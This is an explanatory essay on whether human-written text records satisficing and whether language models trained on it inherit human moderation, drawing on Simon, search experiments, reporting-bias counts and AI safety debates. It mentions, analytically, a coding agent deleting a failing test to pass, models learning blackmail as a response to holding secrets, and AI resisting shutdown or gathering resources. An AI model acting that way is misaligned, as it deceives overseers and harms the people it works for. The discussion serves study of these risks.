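# Whether human-written text records satisficing human behavior

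## What satisficing is, and why it matters whether text records it

Satisficing means looking through options until one meets a set standard, then taking it and ending the search. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to maximizing, in which people choose whichever option best meets their goals, however long they must search for it. The distinction now also matters for artificial intelligence. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, on enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. A system that pursues a goal as far as possible could do a good deal of damage along the way, so it would be good if models learned from that text to settle for good enough, as people do. Whether they could depends partly on whether the text records this habit.

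### Simon's definition

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that to maximize, a person would have to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know the outcome of each action, or at least the probability of each possible outcome. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

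His main simplification was to value each outcome as either satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0). The boundary is the aspiration level, the standard an option must meet for the search to end. In his example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that is at least that high. When options differ in several respects, as jobs do in salary, climate and prestige, each respect has its own aspiration level, and an option is satisfactory only if it meets all of them.

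The aspiration level also changes, rising when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falling when the search is hard, until some option meets it. Simon himself called this principle vague, but it matters for machines because it makes what counts as enough depend on how hard the search is.

Simon used the word "satisfice" in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), the sequel to the 1955 paper, which does not contain the word. He concluded in the sequel that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize.

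Suppose a tenant has twenty flats to view and gives each a mark out of 100 after viewing it. Her aspiration level is 70. The first five flats get 55, 62, 74, 68 and 90, and none of the other fifteen beats 90. Under a satisficing rule she signs for the third flat, the first to reach 70, giving up 16 marks and saving 17 viewings. Under a maximizing rule she views all twenty, because she cannot know that the fifth is the best until she has seen the rest, and then goes back for it.

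Someone who stops at a threshold is not necessarily satisficing in Simon's sense, because an optimizer can stop at one too. In an appendix, Simon worked out how a house seller who knew the odds of every future offer would maximize the expected price. Each day, the seller sets an acceptance price equal to what they can expect by refusing that day's offer and acting optimally from the next day. These prices are calculated backward from the last day. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must accept whatever is offered on the last day. The last offer averages $15,000, so that is the acceptance price the day before. On that day, half the offers are higher, averaging $17,500, and the seller refuses the rest and can expect $15,000 the next day. The expected price is therefore $16,250, which becomes the acceptance price one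 day earlier.

This seller and a satisficer look much the same from the outside, but their thresholds come from different places. Simon's ordinary seller, who doesn't know the odds, starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price until a sale goes through, "without ever making probability calculations".

### Stopping early, wanting only so much, and making mistakes

A tenant who ends up in the 74-mark flat may have stopped searching early. She may instead have limited wants, and be equally happy with any flat that scores above 70. Or she may have viewed all twenty, wanted the best, and misjudged the heating bills. Early stopping and limited wants are both forms of moderation, meaning limited pursuit of a goal, whereas someone can make a mistake even while pursuing a goal without limit.

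People often confuse stopping a search early with having limited wants, and Simon's two-valued scale makes that mistake easy. He anticipated the objection that any rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are very satisfactory. One of his replies was about the search, in which the seller may have to answer each offer before seeing the next. Another was about what the seller wants, since additional money may be worth so little beyond some point that a two-valued scale is a fair approximation.

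A free and accurate list of all twenty marks would separate the cases. The tenant would now take the 90 if she had been making mistakes or merely stopping early, just as Simon's seller takes the highest of several acceptable offers that arrive on the same day. Only a tenant with limited wants might still sign for the 74.

Early stopping, limited wants and mistakes would reach a language model by different routes. A model could learn early stopping only from text that shows which options came up, in what order, and where the search ended. Even then, a model that copied Simon's whole rule would raise its aspiration level when search is easy, and software can often examine options with far less effort than a tenant needs to visit flats. It could learn limited wants from accounts of people who turn down a promotion or say that they have enough money, and those wants could keep it moderate however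 fast it searched. It would also pick up mistakes, since text is full of them, but they offer little reassurance, because a system that aims for the most and misses will get closer to it as its skill improves.

### How far people satisfice

Final choices reveal very little about whether a person satisficed, because almost any choice fits the satisficing model if nobody knows the order in which the person looked at the options. The tenant, for example, may have taken the 74 because she never saw the 90. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, gives two signs to look for when the search is visible. A satisficer should choose the last option she examined, unless she examined them all, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether she keeps looking. *A Satisficing Choice Model*, a marketing study, likewise uses an experiment that recorded consumers'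 search along with their choices.

To observe how people search, Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), gave New York University students lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written out in words as a chain of three or seven additions and subtractions. Students received the value of the sum they picked in rounds drawn at random. In one experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time, and their choices were worth an average of $3.12 less than the best option, about 17 percent of its value. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65 percent of the time.

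To follow the search, Caplin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 76 students in which the computer recorded each student's current selection at a random, undisclosed moment within two minutes. Students therefore had an incentive to keep the best option they had found selected at all times. Most switched from lower to higher sums, as people would if they worked out one option at a time, and 68 of the 76 did so more consistently than nearly all simulated students who switched at random. Most also stopped once they held a sum above a certain value, which the researchers estimated at between $6.36, for ten complicated options, and $15.54, for forty simple ones. A fixed threshold for each kind of list accounted for about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78 percent with complicated ones, compared with 50 percent if stopping were arbitrary.

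They also tested whether the students had looked at everything but miscalculated. The errors needed to fit the choices were implausibly large, and a simulation with errors of that size predicted a failure rate of only 44 percent on the hardest lists, compared with the students' actual rate of 81 percent. Early stopping explains these results much better than miscalculation does.

Whether the students were stopping at the best possible point is a further matter. For someone who knows the spread of prizes, as they did, and faces a constant cost of looking, the optimal threshold $\bar{u}$ solves

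$$\int_{\bar{u}}^{\infty} (z-\bar{u})\,dF(z) = \frac{\kappa}{q}$$

where $z$ is the value of an option, $F$ is the distribution of those values, $\kappa$ is the cost of one more period of looking, and $q$ is the chance that a period of looking is enough to work out an option. In words, the person should stop when the expected gain from one more option no longer covers the expected cost of working it out. The length of the list appears nowhere in the formula, yet the students set higher thresholds for longer lists. Caplin and colleagues suggest that they may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a longer search also teaches people what is available.

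This is good evidence that people stop searching early, but no evidence that they want only a limited amount, because there is no reason to think any of these students would have turned down a larger sum shown to them plainly. When the researchers presented the options as ordinary numbers, the students made hardly any mistakes, and when choosing among ten simple sums, they missed the best one only 7 percent of the time. The students settled for less because finding the best option took effort, and they did so much less often when it was easy to find.

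People also differ in how strongly they say they seek the best. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) asked 1,747 people in seven groups, including students, health workers, travelers at a train station and potential jurors, to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with 13 statements, such as "I never settle for second best". Average scores ran from 1.15 to 6.62, with a mean of 3.88, near the middle of the scale. High scorers also reported more regret and less happiness. The results do not show a population of satisficers with a few exceptions, or how often anybody satisfices, since they rest on what people say about themselves. The statements also cover quite different things, from trouble finding a gift for a friend to writing several drafts of even simple things, and someone might settle for an acceptable flat but still rewrite the email about it several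 times. In *On The Meaning And Measurement Of Maximization*, Cheek and Schwartz (2016) later narrowed the concept to the goal of choosing the best, pursued by searching through alternatives, and treated regret and difficulty in deciding as causes or results.

Whether satisficing makes sense also depends on the stakes. A person stops searching early because more information isn't worth the effort of getting it. According to *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), this reasoning is obvious for choosing a restaurant, a little less obvious for choosing a university, and perhaps "flatly unpersuasive" when a decision can affect life and death. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, Simon thought that business firms satisfice too, because their members have limited rationality and often contradictory goals. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon named Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton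 Friedman among the economists who had placed this line of work outside economics.

Competition pushes people harder. As Schwartz and colleagues point out, a person can usually judge "good enough" in absolute terms, while judging "the best" often requires a comparison with others. Where only the winner gets anything, as in a tender or a championship final, good enough means better than every rival, so the strongest rival sets the aspiration level. Chess players try to win outright, yet they plainly satisfice in their search. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about $10^{24}$ variations, and that a player looking for a good move rather than the best can get by with examining fewer than a hundred. A limited search can therefore serve a goal that a person pursues without restraint, and much high-stakes professional work is probably like this.

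### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and usually largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty at each step is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that seven in ten passages about tenants who have just found an acceptable flat continue with the tenant signing the lease. If nothing earlier in those passages helps distinguish the cases, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 0.7, regardless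 of how often tenants sign outside the text.

Developers call the result a base model. To continue a document, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Depending on how the document begins, the same model may continue it as a tenant who takes the first decent place or as one who compares forty places in a spreadsheet.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks. Developers commonly train it on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Stopping once a result is good enough does not raise the score unless developers design the score to reward it.

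### The inheritance argument

The argument that a model will be moderate because people are can now be set out in four premises:

1. People mostly satisfice.
2. Text records what they do.
3. A text predictor learns what the text records.
4. The trained model acts as it has learned.

Writers on AI safety disagree about how strong this argument is. The experiments above support the claim that people satisfice in the sense of stopping early when search is costly, but they provide little evidence that people's wants are limited. It follows fairly directly from the training penalty that a predictor learns the patterns in its training text, at least those that are frequent enough. It is less certain that the finished model acts on what it learned, because post-training comes in between, but researchers can check this by observing what models do.

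The main question here is whether text records satisficing, since people do not write down everything they do. A tenant who takes the third flat she sees has little reason to tell anyone how she chose it. If she does mention the flat, she will probably leave out the search, and without it a reader cannot tell whether she stopped early, wanted little, or made a mistake. A tenant who compared forty flats has more to tell. If 90 tenants in 100 satisfice and 10 maximize, and a maximizer is nine times as likely to write about the search, half the accounts would come from maximizers. A predictor that learned those accounts perfectly would predict maximizing as often as satisficing.

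## Arguments about what a predictor learns from a selected record

### The selection formula

In the last example, maximizing tenants wrote half the accounts of flat-hunting because each was nine times as likely to write one. The same arithmetic works for any behavior. Suppose that a behavior makes up a share $p$ of the episodes in life, and that each such episode is $w$ times as likely as any other to end up in the record. Its share of the record is then

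$$q = \frac{pw}{pw + (1-p)}$$

An episode ends up in the record only if someone writes it down and someone keeps the text, so the two chances multiply. If people are four times as likely to write about one kind of episode as another, and five times as likely to keep what they wrote, $w$ is 20.

Suppose people pursue 5 of 100 episodes to the limit, and let $w$ be 20, so each of those 5 counts as 20 in the record. Together they count as 100, against 95 for the rest, so 5 percent of the episodes make up 100/195 of the record, or about 51 percent.

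Selection multiplies a behavior's odds by $w$, here from 5:95 to 100:95, so the behavior makes up half the record once $w$ reaches $(1-p)/p$. A behavior with a 1 percent share in life needs a weight of 99. These numbers are illustrations, but researchers have counted real cases of reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens.

Selection need not favor driven behavior. People who turn down a promotion to see more of their children sometimes write essays about it, while colleagues who work every weekend may write nothing. In that case, the weight on working to the limit is below 1. Length also matters, because a model trains on tokens, not episodes. If accounts of exhaustive searches are five times the usual length, a weight of 4 in episodes becomes 20 in tokens.

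### Selection within a context

A predictor learns what tends to follow a given beginning, rather than a single overall share of driven episodes, and a beginning usually reveals a good deal about the situation. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 episodes are championship campaigns and 960 are everyday choices. People pursue all 40 campaigns to the limit, but only 10 of the everyday choices, and a campaign is 25 times as likely as an everyday choice to enter the record. Driven episodes then make up 5 percent of life and about 52 percent of the record (1,010 of 1,960). Among everyday choices, they are still 10 in 960, or about 1 percent, in both life and the record. A predictor given the opening of a story about buying a toaster can draw on other stories about toasters, and the championships don't affect its prediction.

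The distortion depends on whether people who went to the limit were more likely to leave a record than other people in the same situation. If 5 percent went to the limit and they were twice as likely to write about it, they account for 10/105 of the passages, or about 9.5 percent. The predictor would overestimate how often people go to the limit, but about nine in ten of its continuations would still be moderate. The amount of biography and sports reporting in a training set therefore proves little about how a model will behave in ordinary situations.

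The problem comes back when selection is strong inside the context, as it was for the tenants, who were all looking for flats, or when the context is vague or new. For example, very few people have ever written a document that opens with a developer telling an AI agent to cut a company's cloud bill. The model has to rely on the most similar text in its training data, probably engineering reports and business case studies, whose authors had more reason to write when the savings were large. What the model learned about toasters may not help much in this case.

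### Finished work and the search behind it

Even in the right context, published work usually leaves out the search behind it, as the tenant's account of her flat probably would. Suppose a writer's drafts vary in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, so the average draft scores 0.5. If she publishes the first draft that scores above 0.5, her published work averages 0.75, and she needs two drafts on average. If she writes ten drafts and publishes the best, her published work averages 10/11, or about 0.91.

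Readers can't tell from a high average which rule she used. A satisficer who accepts the first draft that scores at least 9/11, about 0.82, also averages 0.91, and needs only five or six drafts on average. One who accepts nothing below 0.9 needs ten drafts on average and scores 0.95 on average, higher than the writer who keeps the best of ten. Excellent text can therefore come from a satisficer with a high aspiration level.

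Published work is better than a first attempt, so a model that learns to produce it will write in one pass what took people several. Yudkowsky (2023), an American writer known for his warnings about AI, makes a related point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*: people spend hours or days on much of the text online, while a model has to predict each piece of it in a fixed number of steps. Yet the writers also stopped at good enough, and hardly any of the record is the best they could have done with unlimited time. If that best scores 1 and the record averages 0.75, learning to predict the record does not push a model toward 1.

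But the model doesn't learn the stopping rule from this kind of text. Suppose a developer has it generate ten drafts and keep the best. Each draft resembles the satisficer's published work and scores between 0.5 and 1, and the best of ten averages about 0.95. Although a satisficer wrote all the training text, the system picks the highest score in ten tries, because the developer's program decides when to stop. A model has a better chance of learning when to stop from text that preserves the search, such as edit histories, laboratory notebooks, and forum threads in which someone asks for advice, reports back and eventually buys something.

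### The case for inherited moderation

Several writers have argued over how much human restraint a model learns. None of the works discussed here reports a new experiment on moderation, though some draw on other people's results.

Salib and Goldstein (2025) make the most direct case in favor in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, an essay for AI Frontiers. They begin with an older worry that a capable AI could have almost any goal, and that gathering resources or resisting shutdown would help with nearly all of them. In their retelling of Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely sure of the count, so it ends up converting the solar system into equipment for counting more accurately. Salib and Goldstein reply that language models get their abilities mainly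 by imitating people, so the models' goals should roughly resemble people's. They find it hard to imagine a chatbot recounting its paperclips forever, and they write that language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind".

The paperclip machine is a good test because its goal is limited, but it has no point at which it stops checking the count. People do stop, and most would count twice at most, but nobody writes down the decision not to count again, so a warehouse report gives the count without it. A model might still learn the habit indirectly, because a report moves on to something else after the count, and a model that predicts reports will do the same. Salib and Goldstein don't test this. Their evidence is an impression of how models behaved up to May 2025, mostly in conversation, and a chatbot that answers and then waits for the next question has few opportunities to recount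 anything.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue more specifically about language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. As one example, they discuss an experiment in which researchers used rewards to train a different kind of AI to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved the system to a setting with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as well as chests. They argue that a language agent would collect only as many keys as it needed, because the underlying model understands that spare keys don't help.

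An agent that leaves spare keys behind comes close to moderation, but it limits only the means and still opens every chest it can. A maximizer that understood keys would also leave the spare ones if picking them up had some downside. The model has learned from text what keys are for, and a system can use that knowledge to pursue an unlimited goal.

The argument about instructions is more promising. In another experiment, researchers wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the red brick over. A language model can correctly interpret a request to put one brick on top of another. If nearly everyone who says "find me a flat" means a decent flat by the end of the month, a model that has learned what people mean has learned a limit along with the goal. It's less certain that a model can learn this limit from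 text, since people tend to leave out what they expect the listener to know already.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini calculate that the design of language agents could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI from another researcher's estimate of about 10 percent to about 0.05 percent, or to 1.9 percent on more modest assumptions. The reductions they used in the calculation are their own judgments.

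Laziness might also make a model moderate. Far more people pretend to be busy at work than try to take over the world, and they trade advice online about how to look busy. Companies also have reasons to prefer models that use less computing power. A model that learned from such people, under such pressure, might do the minimum. But a system can avoid effort and still pursue the highest score. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program does both. This kind of restraint would also weaken if computing became cheaper, and the pressure to save computing power comes from companies, not from the text the model learns from.

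### Whether predicting people makes a model like them

Yudkowsky disputes the assumption, made in the case for inherited moderation, that a model which predicts restrained people will itself be restrained. He argues that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. A person can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model would have to factorize the product to predict them. Similarly, someone who makes up nonsense words only has to say them, while a predictor has to work out which ones that person will make up. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has become as intelligent as the people who wrote the text.

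He applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Training teaches a model to predict human errors, but a mind that can predict someone's errors need not make them itself. He concludes that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way people do. On this view, a model could predict that the tenant will stop searching and sign for the third flat, yet have no tendency to settle for a good-enough option itself.

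The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes an article titled *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* The article develops the idea with the example of an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar as an individual. She doesn't become drunk by doing this. If she did, she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol and predict both of them worse, so training that rewarded good predictions would steer her away from drunkenness.

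The actress example works better for drunkenness than for satisficing. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, but taking the first decent flat she finds the next time she moves would not, so there is no obvious reason for training on prediction to remove that habit or to give it to her. The more useful point for moderation is that a language model doesn't learn to play an average person. Averaging matters in some cases, because different people's errors can cancel out, but a model doesn't acquire a single satisficing character just because most people satisfice.

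In the longest reply under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter accepts that the training task has no ceiling at human intelligence but objects to what Yudkowsky infers from it. The commenter argues that people and models predict with limited resources, so we can infer very little about what a real model learns from what would lower its penalty in principle. People would also gain from predicting lottery numbers, but they don't learn to. A predictor with limited resources has to use them sparingly, and the commenter suggests that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that led to it.

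Satisficing is systematic in this sense. To predict whether the tenant will sign, a model needs her aspiration level and her rating of the flat, because she decided only by comparing the two. A model would probably learn that comparison before it learned anything more complex. It would then contain a working stopping rule, though it might apply the rule only when continuing stories about people like her.

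Yudkowsky replied that he was answering the narrower claim that a model that learns to imitate people can't acquire abilities people lack. The commenter agreed that this claim is false. In a later review under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, another commenter complained that the title is about what models are, while the argument is about their training task. That complaint seems fair, and it matters for moderation because a task that rewards superhuman prediction doesn't determine how the resulting model behaves when someone lets it act.

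Some other commenters under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* doubted that real models could ever predict well enough for the argument to matter. Others found that they could better anticipate what a model would write by thinking of it as an imitator. One commenter, crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised the concern that on long tasks, each token a model generates takes it a little further from text that people wrote. In a chess commentary, it might write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then continue from a position that no chess book contains. Models have become better at catching such mistakes since 2023, but when an agent works from pages of its own output, its training data still contains few examples of people behaving in that context, moderately or otherwise.

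Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, rejects the actress analogy for a different reason. He studies the safety of a future kind of AI that would learn much as brains do, and he stresses that base models learn very differently. Someone who sees another person queuing for ice cream learns something about the queue, but joins it only if they want ice cream. Training a base model on a text directly makes it more likely to write the same thing, without needing any desire to imitate. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky has human prediction in mind, in which people expect something and then decide separately what to do about it.

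Byrnes has the stronger argument for a base model. Such a model writes by sampling from its predictions, so if it gives the tenant a 0.7 chance of signing, she will sign in about seven of ten samples. We can know this without knowing what inside the model produces the characters it writes. The comparison to an actress becomes more relevant once further training gives the model a goal, because it could then use what it knows about people without behaving as they do.

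### Solutions without limits, and coercion as ordinary behavior

Even if models do act as they predict, their moderation depends on which parts of human conduct reached the text. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models can skip the limits that make people settle. He starts from Simon's point that people can't compute the best choice in any but the simplest settings, and writes a person's decision in a strategic game as

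$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta$$

where $y_{\text{strategic}}$ is the answer that classical theory recommends and $\delta$ is everything people do differently, which he attributes to their limited powers of computation. For a famous game, a model doesn't need those powers. Textbooks, research papers and exam answers already contain the solution, so the model can retrieve it and bypass the limit that produces $\delta$ in people.

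The problem of the finished draft also applies to decisions. Mathematicians have worked out how to maximize the chance of choosing the best of many options when they arrive in random order and one can't go back to an earlier one. The rule is to pass over roughly the first 37 percent and then take the next option that beats all of them. Few tenants search this way, but the rule is widely explained online, and a model may well recommend it to someone who asks for help finding a flat.

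But people also write about how they settled, and a model can learn from that too. Teo anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that a suitable prompt can make a model act as fair-minded or as loss-averse as people are, but argues that the model is then retrieving examples of limited thinking rather than thinking under a limit itself. The difference matters to researchers who want to use models in place of human subjects, but it matters less for moderation, since a model that has copied the habit of stopping will still stop.

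Teo's $\delta$ also combines limited computation with people's preferences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers below about 30 percent of the sum. They surely know that a little money is more than none, so they probably refuse because they object to unfair offers. Several of the game experiments that Teo reviews also found models more generous or more cooperative than people, which puts the models further from the classical answer than people are.

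Teo presents no data and offers the theory for later experiments to test. He expects models to have limits when they reason through a problem whose solution they can't retrieve, but he attributes these to the computing budget and to how much text the model can handle at once. Such limits could end a search early even if the model had no standard for a good enough answer, and they would ease as budgets grew.

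Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, question whether human-like conduct would be reassuring. Their paper is also conceptual and has no new data. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to one another in four basic ways: by sharing, by rank, by balanced exchange and by price. They argue that blackmail combines the leverage of rank with the logic of a price, and lies on a continuum with ultimatums, debt traps and unequal treaties. They grant that most text is cooperative, because most dealings between people are stable, repeated and fairly safe, and they expect models to cooperate by default. But when the stakes are high, power is unequal and there are few ways out, people have often used threats, and a model that has learned from their text may do the same.

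This claim concerns behavior within a context, and selection could make the problem worse than Sornette and colleagues suggest. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who hold a damaging secret use it as a threat, and that each threat is 50 times as likely to enter the record as a case of someone keeping quiet. Threats would then make up 50 of every 149 accounts, or about a third. A model could learn that blackmail is a common response to holding a secret, even though 99 in 100 people refrain. Sornette and colleagues write that models reproduce "the full statistical landscape of behaviors humans themselves enact", but a selected record would misrepresent how common those behaviors are, most of all where restraint leaves nothing to report.

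Coercion doesn't require maximizing. A blackmailer may want a modest sum and stop once he has it, so a model could learn limited wants from people and still treat others badly in pursuit of them. Salib and Goldstein similarly point out that being human-like doesn't prevent conflict, since competition between people leads to everything from petty crime to war.

### How long an inheritance could last

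Salib and Goldstein warn that newer reasoning models are no longer pure imitators, because their post-training rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching answers a program can check, as in mathematics. They compare this with the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games and sometimes played in ways people found hard to understand. They think that if imitation made earlier models behave like people, this training may push models back toward the stranger behavior that the older arguments predicted.

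Byrnes illustrates how much such training adds with an example he calls "somewhat-made-up". A model's chance of producing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before any training and 0.1 percent after text prediction. It rises to 1 percent after training on ratings from people or other AI systems, and to 30 percent after training on checkable answers. Text prediction therefore raises the chance by a factor of $10^{47}$, and the later training raises it by a factor of 300. Byrnes concludes that post-training mostly makes the model favor some of its existing patterns over others, but says this could change if developers scale it up enough.

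The same reasoning gives little reason to expect a model to stay moderate. Suppose that after text prediction a model behaves moderately nine times in ten and goes all out the other time. Post-training could bring the all-out behavior to 90 percent by making it nine times as common, a far smaller change than the factor of 300 in Byrnes's example. It could do this without teaching the model anything new, because the text already contained both kinds of behavior.

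Byrnes has a similar worry about kindness. He thinks current models are mostly kind without a hidden motive because most kindness in internet text has no hidden motive, and that rewarding models for success by any means gradually reduces this advantage. He also notes that training text differs from human behavior, since much of it is fiction or data dumps.

A later post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), extends the worry to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Byrnes sees two ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can imitate skilled people, in which case it won't be ruthless by default, because the people it imitates aren't. Or it can search for whatever actions will bring about an outcome, in which case it will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. He argues that only such a search could take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so developers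 will eventually either build it into language models or replace them with something else.

Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and hoping to find new sciences inside. Some process in the box would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that the process could work for that long only if it judged ideas by their results, and that its judgments would matter more and the original text less as the centuries passed.

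A commenter objects that very good imitators of people would invent things as people do and might also have human social instincts. Byrnes answers that models are good at imitating "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not at imitating how Joe changed during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to an entirely new subject. Text seldom records that change either, since people publish textbooks far more often than they publish the month of confusion before they understood the subject. If developers fill this gap with training that rewards results, a model will learn when to stop searching from whatever those rewards favor.

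## How often things are written about and how often they happen

The selection formula depends on how much more likely people are to record one kind of episode than another. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) is the starting point for most later studies of this question. At the time, computer scientists were building programs to learn everyday facts from large amounts of text, and many assumed that the more often people write about something, the more common it is. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption against about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They found a gap between how often things are written about and how often they happen, which they called reporting bias.

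### Murders, races and plane crashes

In that text, "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times, although everyone breathes thousands of times a day and very few people commit murder. "Was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time" (368,922 to 23,997). "Won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race" (66,011 to 10,430), even though most races have at least as many losers as winners. Embarrassment about losing can't fully explain this, because neutral phrases such as "ran the race" and "entered the race" together appear only 22,512 times.

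These counts are crude. "Was late" must include many sentences like "it was late when we got home", which have nothing to do with punctuality. Gordon and Van Durme also give results from Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences, for a separate collection of books, news, blogs and encyclopedia articles. Knext extracted 31,168 claims that a person may be late and 14 that a person may be on time, so remarks about the hour don't explain the imbalance. But it found breathing more often than murder (41,215 times to 16,890), partly because it discards any mention of murder that lacks a victim. The ratios therefore depend a good deal on the counting method.

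For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with US accident statistics from 2006. The last column is the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles traveled per crash | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

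Mile for mile, motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes, yet people write about motorcycle crashes less than half as often as plane crashes. Planes account for about 1 in 54,000 of these crashes and 23 percent of the mentions. A plane crash gets roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, a far larger weight than the 20 and 99 in the earlier examples. This figure is rough because the text also covers other countries and years, and thousands of articles may describe the same crash. But repetition is one way a record becomes selective, because each of those articles can end up in a model's training data.

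### Why people leave out the ordinary

Gordon and Van Durme propose two reasons why events appear in text more or less often than they happen. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't normally say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the listener can work out the second part. The other is that people write what they think will interest others.

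How surprising a fact is and how much people care about it can have opposite effects on whether it gets reported. People report unsurprising facts if they care about them, so an article about a forest fire will list the homes it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed. They also leave out unusual facts that don't matter, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. What gets reported also depends on genre, since sports pages cover far more sport than crime.

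Both causes apply to the tenant who takes the third flat she sees, because her decision is easy to assume and dull to read about. If she does write about it, she is more likely to do so on a flat-hunting forum than in a newspaper.

### Failure as well as success

Murders, crashes and late arrivals are written about often, so text doesn't simply favor people who go to the limit. Being on time is the closest thing in these counts to a satisficer's result, since it means meeting a standard that nobody gets extra credit for exceeding, and it is mentioned far less often than being late. People write more about winning a race than losing one, because winning is rarer and more interesting. But the race counts don't show who tried hardest, since the losers may have trained as much as the winner.

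Failures can still distort what a model learns about satisficing. Suppose that 10 of 100 tenants who take the first decent flat come to regret it, and that they are 15 times as likely to write about their choice as the other 90. Regret would then feature in 150 of every 240 accounts, or about 63 percent. A model trained on these accounts would have many examples of people settling for good enough, but would predict that settling usually goes badly. It is hard to tell whether that would make the model more or less moderate.

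These counts show that the weights can be very large and that routine, adequate behavior tends to be underrepresented, but none of them measures satisficing itself. Researchers would need to compare how often people stop at a good-enough option in some ordinary kind of choice with how often written accounts of the same kind of choice describe people doing so. The first rate could perhaps come from an experiment that records the search, as Caplin and colleagues did.

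### Indirect traces of ordinary behavior

Ordinary behavior can still leave indirect traces in text. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" is only worth saying because people normally sleep every day. Mentioning that an expected result didn't happen, as in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", implies that it usually does. Gordon and Van Durme suggest learning from sentences like these, though they note that text has many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

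Gordon and Schubert (2012) had already turned this idea into a method in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*. They took everyday events, such as eating lunch or playing video games, and searched books, newspapers, blogs and Wikipedia for three kinds of clue. A complaint like "Bob hasn't slept in two days" suggests that people normally sleep more often than that. A mention of the last time someone did something suggests an upper limit on how often they do it, since nobody who showers daily would say "I took a shower last year". Phrases such as "daily" or "every week" give a frequency directly. The program then assigned each event a frequency, from hourly to yearly. When the clues differed widely, it chose the more frequent option to allow for exaggeration. For example, if people claimed not to have slept for days and for years, it used days.

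Two judges rated 200 of the results on a scale from 1 (agree that the frequency is reasonable) to 5 (disagree). Their averages were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning toward agreement and being unsure. Guessing "daily" for everything scored worse, at 3.06 and 3.51, although on a wider set of events. The program also missed some habits. Of 100 events it had classed as irregular, the judges thought about 30 could reasonably be regular. So the text does contain traces of how often things happen, but this simple program recovered them only roughly.

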